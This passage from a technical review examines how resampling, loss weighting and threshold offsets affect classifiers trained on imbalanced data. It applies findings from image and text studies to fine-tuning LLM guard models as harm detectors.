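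The second and last rows are useful to compare because their accuracy on common classes is almost the same. The jointly trained class-balanced network classifies 15.5% of the rare images correctly, compared with 27.0% for the natural features with a retrained head. This resembles comparing two harm detectors at the same false-positive rate.

Retraining the head lowered accuracy on common classes from 65.9% to 61.5%. The features are identical before and after, so this loss comes entirely from moving the boundaries. An operator who lowers a detector's threshold makes the same kind of trade-off. The loss was larger on Places-LT, where weight normalization raised accuracy on rare classes from 8.2% to 31.8% but lowered it on common ones from 45.7% to 37.8%.

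Kang and colleagues also tried retraining more than the head in the second stage. Retraining the whole network gave 46.3% overall accuracy, with accuracy on common classes falling to 55.4%. Doing so with a learning rate ten times smaller gave 48.8%, and retraining only the head and the last block of the encoder gave 48.9%. Retraining the head alone gave 49.5%, and it was also more accurate on the rare classes than the other three methods.

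Adding one or two hidden layers to the head lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points on ImageNet-LT and by more than five on iNaturalist. Kang and colleagues take the ImageNet-LT result as a sign that the features already separate the classes well. The extra layers may also have overfit the images from rare classes, which class-balanced sampling repeats many times.

The comparison of sampling schemes comes from ImageNet-LT alone. The results on the other two datasets show only that rebalancing the head works, not which sampling scheme produces the best features. The Places-LT network had also been pretrained on the full, balanced ImageNet.

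### The same test on other images and on text

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *BBN*, ran the test independently of Kang and colleagues, using a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. They trained features with plain training, resampling and reweighting, then fitted heads on each set of features in the same three ways. Plain training gave the best features whichever head they used, but a resampled or reweighted head always beat a plain one on the same features. The best of the nine combinations was plain features with a resampled head.

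They then reused the frozen encoders on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, which has different classes, and found the same pattern. So the advantage of plain training isn't limited to the classes the encoders were trained on.

Zhou and colleagues used this finding to build a network with one branch that uses natural sampling and another that favors rare classes. Training gradually shifts weight from the first branch to the second, and the natural branch still has 75% of the weight halfway through. Gao and colleagues describe a similar schedule in another method, LDAM. Its developers had observed that before the learning rate was lowered, resampling and reweighting both did worse than plain training, so they postponed rebalancing until after that point.

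Of these experiments, the one closest to a guard model uses text. In *The Devil is the Classifier*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to identify how two things named in a sentence are related. Their dataset, FewRel-LT, has 50 kinds of relation and 5,499 training sentences, with 100 times as many sentences for the most common relation as for the rarest. They too tried natural sampling, class-balanced sampling and reweighting at both stages. Natural sampling again gave the best features, although they describe the harm from resampling as slight. Rebalancing the head again helped.

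As on ImageNet-LT, joint training made class-balanced sampling look better than natural sampling. The F1 score, averaged equally over the relations, was 70.1 with natural sampling and 71.6 with class-balanced sampling. Weight normalization reached 72.9. A developer who compared only complete models would conclude that resampling had improved the language model, when it had made the features slightly worse and the head better.

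### Where resampling helps

Other experiments with joint training give conflicting results on whether resampling helps. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, reran the four schemes on CIFAR-100-LT, using the same images and starting weights for each. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, used four datasets, including MNIST-LT (handwritten digits) and Fashion-LT (pictures of clothing). The table compares complete models, without refitted heads. The networks differ between studies, so figures can be compared only within a row.

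| Dataset | Study | Natural | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Kang and colleagues | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | Shi and colleagues | 35.0 | 37.6 |
| FewRel-LT (F1) | Yu and colleagues | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Yuan | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Shi and colleagues | 39.1 | 34.1 |
| Fashion-LT | Shi and colleagues | 45.6 | 80.5 |
| MNIST-LT | Shi and colleagues | 65.8 | 90.8 |

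Many of these results make sense if we consider features and boundaries separately. Class-balanced sampling improves the boundary more than it harms the features on ImageNet-LT and FewRel-LT, but the harm seems larger on CIFAR-100-LT. MNIST-LT and Fashion-LT are exceptions, because class-balanced sampling throughout training also beat features learned with natural sampling and a retrained head by a large margin. Both methods balance the head, so Shi and colleagues conclude that resampling produced better features.

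In Yuan's experiment, the most common class had 500 images and the rarest had five. Class-balanced sampling lowered accuracy on the common classes from 66.7% to 57.7%, and on the rare classes from 10.8% to 9.2%. If it had only moved the boundaries in favor of the rare classes, accuracy on those classes should have risen. Yuan attributes the drop to overfitting. With 10,847 draws per pass, each of the five images in the rarest class comes up about 22 times per pass, or more than 4,000 times over 200 training passes.

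Class-balanced sampling lowered overall accuracy less when the rarest classes had more images. With nine images in the rarest class, it lowered overall accuracy by 4.2 points and left accuracy on rare classes about the same. With 49, the overall drop was 0.6 points. *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) describes a similar trend in a different image task. Oversampling generally matched or improved the results on infrequent classes, but with one of the networks the benefit shrank as the classes got rarer and their examples were sampled more often.

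Progressively balanced sampling looks like the best compromise for a developer who can only train once. On ImageNet-LT, it had the highest accuracy of the jointly trained models, though it was still 2.3 points below retraining the head. In Yuan's most imbalanced setting, it raised accuracy on rare classes from 10.8% to 13.5%, with an improvement in all three runs, and left overall accuracy about the same.

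### What the network learns from repeated examples

Shi and colleagues suggest that repeated examples teach the network incidental context. An MNIST image contains little besides the shape of the digit, but a photograph also has a background. A rare class with five photographs may have only five backgrounds, and a network that sees them thousands of times can learn the backgrounds instead of the object.

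On CIFAR-100-LT, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output showed that the network trained without resampling mostly relied on relevant parts. The network trained with resampling was more likely to rely on irrelevant features, such as an animal's posture or a person in a picture of a vehicle, including in images of common classes.

To test the explanation, they added color to MNIST-LT. Images of the five common digits each got one of ten colors at random, while every image of a given rare digit got the same color. Resampling had greatly improved accuracy on the rare digits in the original dataset, but in the colored one it did worse than natural sampling on both common and rare digits.

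This is good evidence that irrelevant context can make resampling harmful when it would otherwise help, but color may not be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues also randomly changed a quarter of the labels in the colored dataset. Resampling repeats mislabeled rare examples along with the correct ones, which could also do harm.

The gain on the original MNIST-LT might not carry over to larger models either. The network was small, was trained for only eight passes over the data, and described each image with two numbers. With natural sampling it got none of the rare digits right, perhaps because the common digits had taken up most of the space. A language model describes a message with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so this crowding seems less likely.

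If context is the problem, more varied rare examples should help. Shi and colleagues pasted backgrounds from images of common classes onto the repeated images of rare ones, and also trained the same encoder on naturally sampled data. On CIFAR-100-LT with a 100-to-1 imbalance, accuracy was 38.3% with plain training, 42.3% with a retrained head and 45.8% with their method. But adding *mixup*, a standard technique that trains on blends of images, raised the retrained head's accuracy to 45.1%. At a 50-to-1 imbalance, the retrained head with mixup reached 50.9%, compared with 49.6% for pasted backgrounds alone.

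In *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification*, Vigneswaran, Law and colleagues (2021) also blame the lack of variety in repeated images. They leave the encoder unchanged and generate new feature vectors for the rare classes, using the spread of features in similar classes, then train the head on those vectors.

The same problem could arise with harmful prompts. Suppose most of the 500 harmful messages come from a few jailbreak templates that open with the same role-play paragraph. A detector trained on each message 5,000 times per pass might learn to recognize the role-play. It would then flag harmless fiction and miss a harmful request written plainly. This is an inference from images, and none of these experiments tested it on a harm detector. A developer could check for the problem by holding out entire templates, so that the test messages share no wording with the training messages.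 By analogy with the pasted backgrounds, rewriting each harmful request in many styles or placing it inside ordinary conversations might also help, if done before any messages are repeated.

### Two classes instead of a thousand

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with many classes and from scores that weight each class equally. A harm detector usually has two classes and must work at a very low false-positive rate. None of the studies measured recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so their accuracy figures don't show how much recall a detector would gain or lose at that rate.

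The number of classes also affects what the network can learn from common examples. In Yuan's most imbalanced dataset, the rarest class makes up about 1 in 2,200 images, nearly as rare as some harms, but the network learns from the other 99 classes in every batch. To tell a wolf from a fox, it needs features for fur and ears, which may also help it recognize a rare animal. A two-class detector isn't trained to tell recipes from homework, because both are labeled harmless. If it starts from scratch, it might learn too little from natural sampling at 1 in 10,000. A pretrained language model already has useful features, so the BERT experiment is probably the best guide here, even though it had 50 classes.

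Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, theoretically studied a simple two-class model in which each class forms a round cloud of points. The learner must find the direction from one cloud's center to the other's, and the closer its estimate is to that direction, the better its features. They found that when the clouds are equally spread out and the boundary lies midway between them, leaving the classes unweighted gives the best direction, however imbalanced the data. Their derivation uses a method from physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with it.

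Both conditions matter. When Obuchi and Tanaka placed the boundary where it minimized the usual logistic loss, with 20% of the examples in the rare class, ignoring the rare class entirely gave the best direction, a result they call counterintuitive. When the boundary was midway but the clouds had different spreads, giving more weight to the tighter cloud worked better than equal weighting, probably because its points provide more information about the direction.

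Harmless messages cover everything people talk about, so they are unlikely to be spread out in the same way as harmful ones. If the harmful messages are less spread out, this result would favor giving them somewhat more weight. But Obuchi and Tanaka suggest that the spreads may become equal in a trained network because of *neural collapse*, the tendency of examples from one class to end up with nearly identical features late in training. The choice of weights also made very little difference to the best achievable direction in their model.

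*Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (2020) describes two-class medical imaging networks that learn directly to rank diseased cases above healthy ones. The ranking loss compares pairs with one case from each class, which gives both classes equal total influence, much as balanced sampling does. The developers suspected that on difficult images this produced worse features than ordinary training, so they began with ordinary training and switched to the ranking loss later. A follow-up, *Deep AUC Maximization for Medical Image Classification* (2021), says that the reason is still not fully understood. The developers continue to train the encoder in the second stage, whereas Kang and colleagues recommend freezing it.

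*Restoring balance* (2024) found that a deep network learned more accurate features from two equal classes than from a dataset with one rare example for every ten common ones. This seems to conflict with the other experiments, but the balanced dataset also contained more distinct rare examples. The result therefore supports collecting more harmful messages, which the other experiments don't contradict. It provides little evidence about whether to show the network the same messages more often.

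A developer can use the freeze-and-refit test to find out whether sampling changes what a particular detector's encoder learns. For example, the developer could train one copy at the natural base rate, one with 1% harmful draws and one with 50%, then freeze all three encoders, fit the same linear head on each with the same data, and compare the detectors' recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A consistent difference would mean that the sampling had changed what the encoder learned. Detecting such a difference requires several training runs and a good number of harmful test messages, since a recall of 50% measured on 200 harmful messages has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

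## Choosing whether to weight the loss

A developer can also leave the sampling unchanged and multiply the loss on each harmful message. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a weight of 9,999 gives both classes the same total influence, which on average has the same effect as drawing them equally often. However, individual updates vary much more. Most batches of 512 messages contain nothing harmful, but when one harmful message appears, it counts about twenty times as much as the other 511 combined.

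Weights clearly matter for a simple model that can't fit all its training data. It has to make some mistakes, and the weights influence which ones. But a large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't face this trade-off.

### How the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the networks with more weight on dogs labeled more of the test images as dogs. By the end, the share of images labeled as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights.

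The networks also tended to agree about individual images. Byrd and Lipton combined nine runs for each weighting by majority vote, and found that on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The majority vote removes some randomness, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that extreme weights affected the labels no more than the random starting point did.

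The weights' effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, however, the predictions took over 100 passes to settle, and developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Someone who fine-tunes a guard model for a few passes would probably stop while the weights still have an effect.

The weights still had little lasting effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the cat and dog labels. The network could still fit the training data, including the wrong labels. When they removed images from one class and increased its weight to compensate, the networks continued to favor the class with more images, so the number of distinct examples had a lasting effect that the weights did not correct.

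Some common training choices preserve part of the effect of weighting the loss. With *L2 regularization*, which penalizes large network parameters, the loss weights still influenced the final predictions. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve this influence. *Batch normalization* rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch. In a residual network with batch normalization, the loss weights still mattered after 1,000 passes, but their effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. They could not establish why.

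This makes weights hard to set. The strength of the L2 penalty partly determines how much a weight of 100 will change the classifier, but developers usually choose the penalty for other reasons. The penalty also may not help with rare classes. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale. The differently weighted networks converged after about 230 passes, and L2 regularization again preserved some of the weights' effect when the classes were equal in size. When Vo made one class up to 16 times as large as the other, weights didn't correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularization.

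### Why the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton started from theoretical work by Soudry and colleagues on linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, long training with the usual loss moves the classifier's boundary toward the *maximum-margin boundary*, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. This boundary depends only on where the examples are, so copying an example or multiplying its loss doesn't move it.

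Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that this also holds for a weighted loss. They show that after *t* training steps, the difference between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

(ln *n* + *D* + *M*) / (*γ* ln *t*)

Here *n* is the number of examples, *γ* is the margin, *M* limits how extreme the weights can be, and *D* measures how far the weights are from the ones that define the maximum-margin boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, while the denominator grows without limit. But ln *t* grows very slowly. Halving the bound from its value at 1,000 steps requires training for a million steps, so the weights can still matter over any likely length of training.

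The formula also suggests that weighting examples by how close they are to the boundary may be more useful than weighting them by class. *D* is small when the examples near the boundary get the largest weights, and Xu and colleagues found that such weights made training converge faster. For example, a harmless question about explosives might need more weight than a blatantly harmful message that the detector already recognizes.

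If the classes overlap, the effect of the weights doesn't fade. Xu and colleagues divide the data into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part that it can't. In the second part, the weights permanently shift the boundary. A harm dataset could contain an inseparable part if reviewers labeled identical messages differently, since no classifier can match both labels.

A one-dimensional example shows how the fading happens. Suppose *N* harmless messages all have the feature value −1, and all the harmful messages have the value +1. The detector computes the score *ax* + *b* and flags messages with positive scores. Let *w* be the total weight of the harmful messages. With the exponential loss, which is close to the usual logistic loss for confident correct predictions, the total loss is

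*N*e^(*b* − *a*) + *w*e^(−*a* − *b*)

For any given *a*, the loss is lowest when *N*e^*b* = *w*e^(−*b*), so the best constant is *b* = ½ ln(*w*/*N*). The boundary, where the score is zero, is then at

*x* = ln(*N*/*w*) / (2*a*)

With this *b*, the loss is 2√(*Nw*) · e^(−*a*). It always falls as *a* increases, so training keeps increasing *a*. The table shows what happens when *N*/*w* is 10,000 before any extra weighting.

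| *a* | Boundary without extra weight | Boundary with equal class weights | Offset needed to move the boundary by 0.5 | Extra weight needed to move it by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0 | 2.5 | 150 times |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0 | 5 | 22,000 times |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0 | 25 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

At *a* = 5, the unweighted boundary is very close to the harmful messages, so the classifier would miss a new harmful message at 0.8. Equal class weights move the boundary to the midpoint. At *a* = 50, the unweighted boundary is already almost at the midpoint, so weighting changes very little.

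A fixed offset added after training also has less effect as *a* grows, because it moves the boundary by the offset divided by *a*. An offset of 2.5 moves the boundary by 0.5 at *a* = 5 but by only 0.05 at *a* = 50, so the standard offset can be too small for an overconfident network. However, an operator who sets the threshold using held-out messages can apply an offset of 25 as easily as one of 2.5, whereas no developer can train with a weight of 5 × 10²¹.

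The logit-adjusted loss has the same weakness, since its offset also becomes negligible as the logits grow. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, therefore studied the post-hoc offset. In their model, each class is a round cloud of points in a very high-dimensional space. Plain training with a learned constant term misclassifies nearly every new example of some class, but a well-chosen post-hoc offset can correct most of these errors when the signal is strong enough.

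The best offset may differ from the one in Bayes' rule. In Mor and Carmon's model, it is proportional to the number of examples in a class rather than to the logarithm of that number. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on three imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, the proportional offset did slightly better than the logarithmic one on the ten-class version but worse on the other two. In their model, a loss that requires a larger margin for rare classes can do better than an offset when the rare classes have the stronger signal.

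### Where weighting helps

The strongest argument for weighting the loss is that, in practice, training stops after a limited number of steps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With plain training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. A developer who stopped at step 100 would have seen a large benefit from weighting.

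They explain the order with a simplified model. If each common class has *R* times as many examples as each rare class, the last distinction takes √*R* times as long to learn as the first, or 100 times as long when *R* is 10,000. Weights based on the square root of class frequency reduce this ratio to at most 1.41, however large *R* is. The weighted and unweighted models are the same by the end of training.

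This model treats the features of each training example as free parameters, so it can't predict how well a network will classify new messages. It is also less informative about a detector with only two classes, one common and one rare. Such a detector has a single distinction to learn, so weights can't change the order in which it learns distinctions. Weights might still help a detector that sorts messages into several kinds of harm, some much rarer than others.

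Weighting the loss can still do harm after long training. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, trained image networks for 200 epochs with an L2 penalty, which can preserve the effect of weights. Weighting by inverse class frequency gave a higher balanced error than plain training in 11 of 12 settings, though some differences were tiny. The logit-adjusted loss gave a lower error than plain training in all 12. On CIFAR-100-LT with a 100-to-1 imbalance, the error was 61.5% with plain training, 62.2% with weights and 56.2% with the logit-adjusted loss.

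But Cortes and colleagues also tried combining class weights with a different margin for each class. This reduced the error on the same data to 54.0% and gave the lowest error of any method in all six settings with a 1,000-to-1 imbalance. Weights can therefore be part of a good method, even though they helped little by themselves.

Another option is to apply the weights only late in training. Cao and colleagues (2019) used this *deferred reweighting* with LDAM, a loss that gives rarer classes larger margins. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* reports that the combination raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 37.3% to 39.8%, and accuracy on rare classes from 9.9% to 14.4%. These results don't show how much of the gain came from deferring the weights. Cortes and colleagues found that LDAM alone reduced balanced error on a similar dataset by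 1.2 points, about half the combination's overall gain, but the two studies trained their networks differently.

The baseline's main experiment more directly challenges the use of a plain loss to learn features. It trains the whole network with Balanced Softmax, the best-known logit-adjusted loss, then freezes the encoder and retrains the head. The table gives percent accuracy on all classes, then on rare classes. Both CIFAR datasets have a 100-to-1 imbalance.

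| Dataset | Plain training | Plain training, then retrained head | Balanced Softmax | Balanced Softmax, then retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 37.3 / 9.9 | 39.6 / 14.8 | 40.7 / 19.9 | 41.1 / 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 71.3 / 53.4 | 74.4 / 62.2 | 75.7 / 64.3 | 77.8 / 70.2 |
| ImageNet-LT | 46.0 / 22.4 | 49.4 / 32.5 | 51.0 / 38.2 | 49.4 / 45.1 |
| Places-LT | 21.4 / 6.6 | 25.9 / 13.7 | 27.6 / 18.6 | 28.4 / 28.4 |

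After the head was retrained, networks first trained with Balanced Softmax had higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets and the same accuracy on ImageNet-LT. Better features could explain this, but the two methods also retrain the head differently. After Balanced Softmax, the second stage samples all classes equally often while keeping the offset for their original frequencies in the loss. This corrects for the imbalance twice, which pushes the head further toward rare classes. On Places-LT, it was more accurate on rare classes (28.4%) than on common ones (26.2%). Retraining the head the same way on both sets of features would show whether the features are better.

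The design of the head may also help explain why the offset in the loss didn't fade. These networks compute each logit as 30 times the cosine of an angle, so no logit can exceed 30. This is equivalent to capping *a* in the one-dimensional example. At a 100-to-1 imbalance, the offsets for the most common and rarest classes differ by 4.6, which is still large enough to matter.

### Building the cost of mistakes into training

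Developers also use weights when one kind of mistake is worse than another, even if the classes are equally common. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making one class count 99 times as much as any other. The first is to train with a weight of 99 on that class. The second is to train without weights, then multiply the predicted probability of that class by 99 and rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%.

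Both methods were run five times on each task, using chest X-rays and CIFAR images. The table gives the average weighted loss, where lower is better, and a weighted accuracy that counts correct answers on the chosen class 99 times as much as other correct answers. Each value is taken from the best point during training.

| Class given more weight | Share of training images | Loss, weights in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Weighted accuracy, weights in training | Weighted accuracy, adjusted afterwards |
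|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Training on the unweighted loss and adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every task than training on the weighted loss directly. The effect on decisions was much smaller, and there was no difference in two of the X-ray tasks. Each method was evaluated at its best stopping point, so stopping at the wrong time can't explain the result. For pneumonia, adjusting afterwards gave the lower loss after every pass through the training data, in every run.

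Autor and colleagues argue that weighting the loss correctly changes what the network should predict, but can reduce how much learning lowers the loss. With two classes and pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, the best prediction for a case with a true probability *q* of pneumonia is 99*q*/(99*q* + 1 − *q*). A case with a 50% chance of pneumonia should get a prediction of 99%, and a case with a 90% chance should get 99.9%. These predictions are so close that learning to tell such cases apart barely reduces the loss.

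This explanation is less convincing for very rare harms. The same formula turns a probability of 0.1% into 9% and a probability of 1% into 50%, so weighting gives more importance to differences between low probabilities, which are the ones that matter to an operator with a threshold near 1%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the value of learning is higher at extreme probabilities. Still, weighting during training also did worse on pneumonia, the rarest class in their tests.

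The experiment doesn't show that weighting damaged the features. Weighted loss also penalizes poor calibration, so a badly calibrated head on equally good features could produce some of the gap. The evidence is strongest for tasks with many classes. Autor and colleagues suggest that the problem grows with task complexity, since earlier two-class studies had not shown a clear disadvantage.

They also found that weighted training did much better than unweighted training with unadjusted predictions, but this comparison is as misleading as testing detectors at the default threshold of 0.5.

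### When to try weights

A developer should start with an unweighted loss and adjust the threshold. Weights are worth trying if the detector still ranks many harmful training messages below harmless ones when training ends. This can happen when fine-tuning lasts only a few passes, or when the model is too simple to separate the classes. If the detector already separates nearly all of its training messages, adding weights will change little.

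A moderate weight is a sensible first choice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that several earlier studies found that weights based on the square root of class frequency work reliably in practice. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this means a weight of about 100 instead of 9,999.

As with oversampling, the developer should set the threshold from held-out messages instead of the formula. In theory, a weight of 100 raises every logit by ln(100), or about 4.6, but part of this effect may fade during training.

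To justify weighting the loss, the developer should train several weighted and unweighted detectors on the same data and use validation data to choose the best stopping point for each. The unweighted detectors should have longer to train, in case weighting only speeds up learning. The developer should then compare the detectors' recall on new harmful messages at the same false-positive rate. The weights are worth keeping if they raise recall by more than the usual variation between runs. If unweighted detectors reach the same recall with longer training, the weights only save training time.

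## Fine-tuning a language model as a harm detector

Most evidence on sampling and weighting comes from image networks. A few studies have tested guard models and similar fine-tuned detectors, but their results are harder to interpret than they appear.

### Reading a score from the first word

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A guard model such as Llama Guard learns to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so the logits of those two tokens determine its verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert them into a probability of harm:

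P(unsafe) = e^(*z*_unsafe) / (e^(*z*_unsafe) + e^(*z*_safe))

This is the logistic function of *z*_unsafe − *z*_safe, so that difference is the guard's logit. An operator can apply thresholds and offsets to it as with any other classifier.

Software that prints the more probable word applies a threshold of 0.5. An operator who sees only the word "safe" can't tell a message with a score of 0.01 from one with a score of 0.49, and can't lower the threshold to catch the second.

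The instructions to Llama Guard list the categories of harm it should detect. Inan and colleagues score each category separately by listing only one at a time, though this means running the model once per category.

The exact formula can matter at low thresholds. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the probability, over the whole vocabulary, of the word the model writes, and subtracts it from 1 if that word is "safe". Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 95%, "unsafe" 0.1% and all other tokens 4.9%. The *TWGuard* score is 0.05, but the two-token formula gives 0.001. The difference disappears if fine-tuning has taught the model to write only those two words.

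A guard model's score is often a poor estimate of the probability of harm. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Even the best guard for classifying prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's F1 was 92.8% but the gap was 34.9 points. *Temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the gap, especially for classifying responses.

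Moving the threshold can't adapt a guard to every policy. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) sorted messages into five levels of severity and tested guards under a strict, a moderate and a loose policy, refitting the threshold each time. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. Part of this drop comes from the smaller share of test messages that count as harmful, which is 50% under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A guard with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% under both policies would have an F1 of 87% under the strict policy and 79% under the loose one.

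The rest may come from how the guard ranks violations. A guard trained on yes-or-no labels doesn't necessarily learn to score a severe violation above a mild but obvious one. Ding and colleagues therefore trained their own guard to output a severity score from 0 to 100.

### Natural and balanced training data in TWGuard

Chu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training-set class proportions for a guard model. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to recognize harmful prompts in Taiwanese usage, including local slang and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. In their main training set, 7.18% of the prompts were harmful. They also trained on two roughly balanced sets, one including synthetic harmful prompts.

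| Training data | Prompts | Recall | False-positive rate | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama Guard 3) | – | 0.564 | 0.026 | 0.654 |
| 7.18% harmful | 16,267 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.950 |
| Balanced, no synthetic prompts | 1,078 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.952 |

They conclude that training on realistic proportions can help a guard avoid false alarms. The difference, if real, is important because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, these rates imply a precision of about 4.5% for the guard trained on 7.18% harmful prompts and 1.1% for the one trained on the larger balanced set.

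However, the test set has only 532 harmless prompts, on which one guard raised one false alarm and the other raised five. If two equally good guards raised six false alarms between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The difference in recall is similarly small, with the guards catching 125 and 128 of the 133 harmful prompts.

Both differences also go in the direction a threshold shift would produce. Raising the harmful share from 7.18% to 50% should add about 2.6 to every logit, and the comparison uses the fixed label.

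The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on the threshold, so the gap of about 0.02 is better evidence that the ranking differs. But a single harmless prompt could account for that gap. If a guard ranked one harmless prompt above all 133 harmful ones and made no other mistakes, the area would fall from 1 to about 0.966. Chu and colleagues report that both balanced guards seem to have given a few harmless prompts very high scores.

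The training sets also differ in size. The main set and the larger balanced set both contain 1,168 harmful prompts, but the balanced one has about 13,900 fewer harmless prompts. If both guards trained for one pass in batches of 32, the first received about 508 updates and the other 73. A better ranking from the first guard could therefore come from seeing more harmless prompts or from training for longer, so it wouldn't show that balancing the data damages the features.

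The 7.18% figure is also not strictly a natural base rate. Of the 1,302 harmful prompts in the full dataset, 633 are synthetic, 621 come from a bulletin board and only 48 come from conversations with a chatbot. The harmless prompts are ones that automated screening had rated low in toxicity. Real traffic probably contains more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the false-positive rate could be higher there.

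The clearest result in the table is that local data helps. Fine-tuning on only 1,078 prompts raised the area from 0.654 to 0.952, and the choice between natural and balanced data seems to matter much less.

### Resampling for harmful responses and threats

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared six strategies for handling imbalanced data. They collected 41,944 responses from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. About half the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. The base rate of harm can therefore depend heavily on whether a detector judges prompts or responses.

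The strategies were the standard loss, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling, and *focal loss*, which reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share to 20%, oversampling by using each harmful response about 6.5 times and undersampling by dropping roughly 85% of the harmless ones. The table shows the best strategy for each classifier and its results on the test set.

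| Classifier | Winning strategy | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | standard loss | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 3 | weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 |
| WildGuard | oversampling | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 |
| LAYA | focal loss | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 |

Mishra and colleagues say that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well on data this imbalanced, yet they selected the standard loss for DeBERTa. They chose the strategy with the highest recall on a validation set, using F1 to break near-ties. That set had only about 190 harmful responses, so a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and some strategies may have been selected by chance. A strategy can also raise recall just by making the classifier flag more responses. They report test results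 only for the selected strategies, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

The classifier's input had a much clearer effect. After fine-tuning on prompts with their responses, Llama Guard 3 had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.052 with only the prompt as input and 0.885 with the response added. With the first 30% of the response, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the area they reached with the full response.

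The threshold transferred less well. At the threshold fitted on full responses, Llama Guard 3 flagged almost everything when it was given no response. A monitor that checks responses as they are generated may therefore need a different threshold at each stage. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead trains a model to estimate, from the first ten steps of generation, the probability that the finished response will be unsafe.

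Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, report results with and without resampling. They made four imbalanced datasets by combining 915 threatening texts with either 5,000 or 10,000 non-threatening ones from one of two sources. To resample, they repeated the threatening texts in the training data until the two classes were equal in size.

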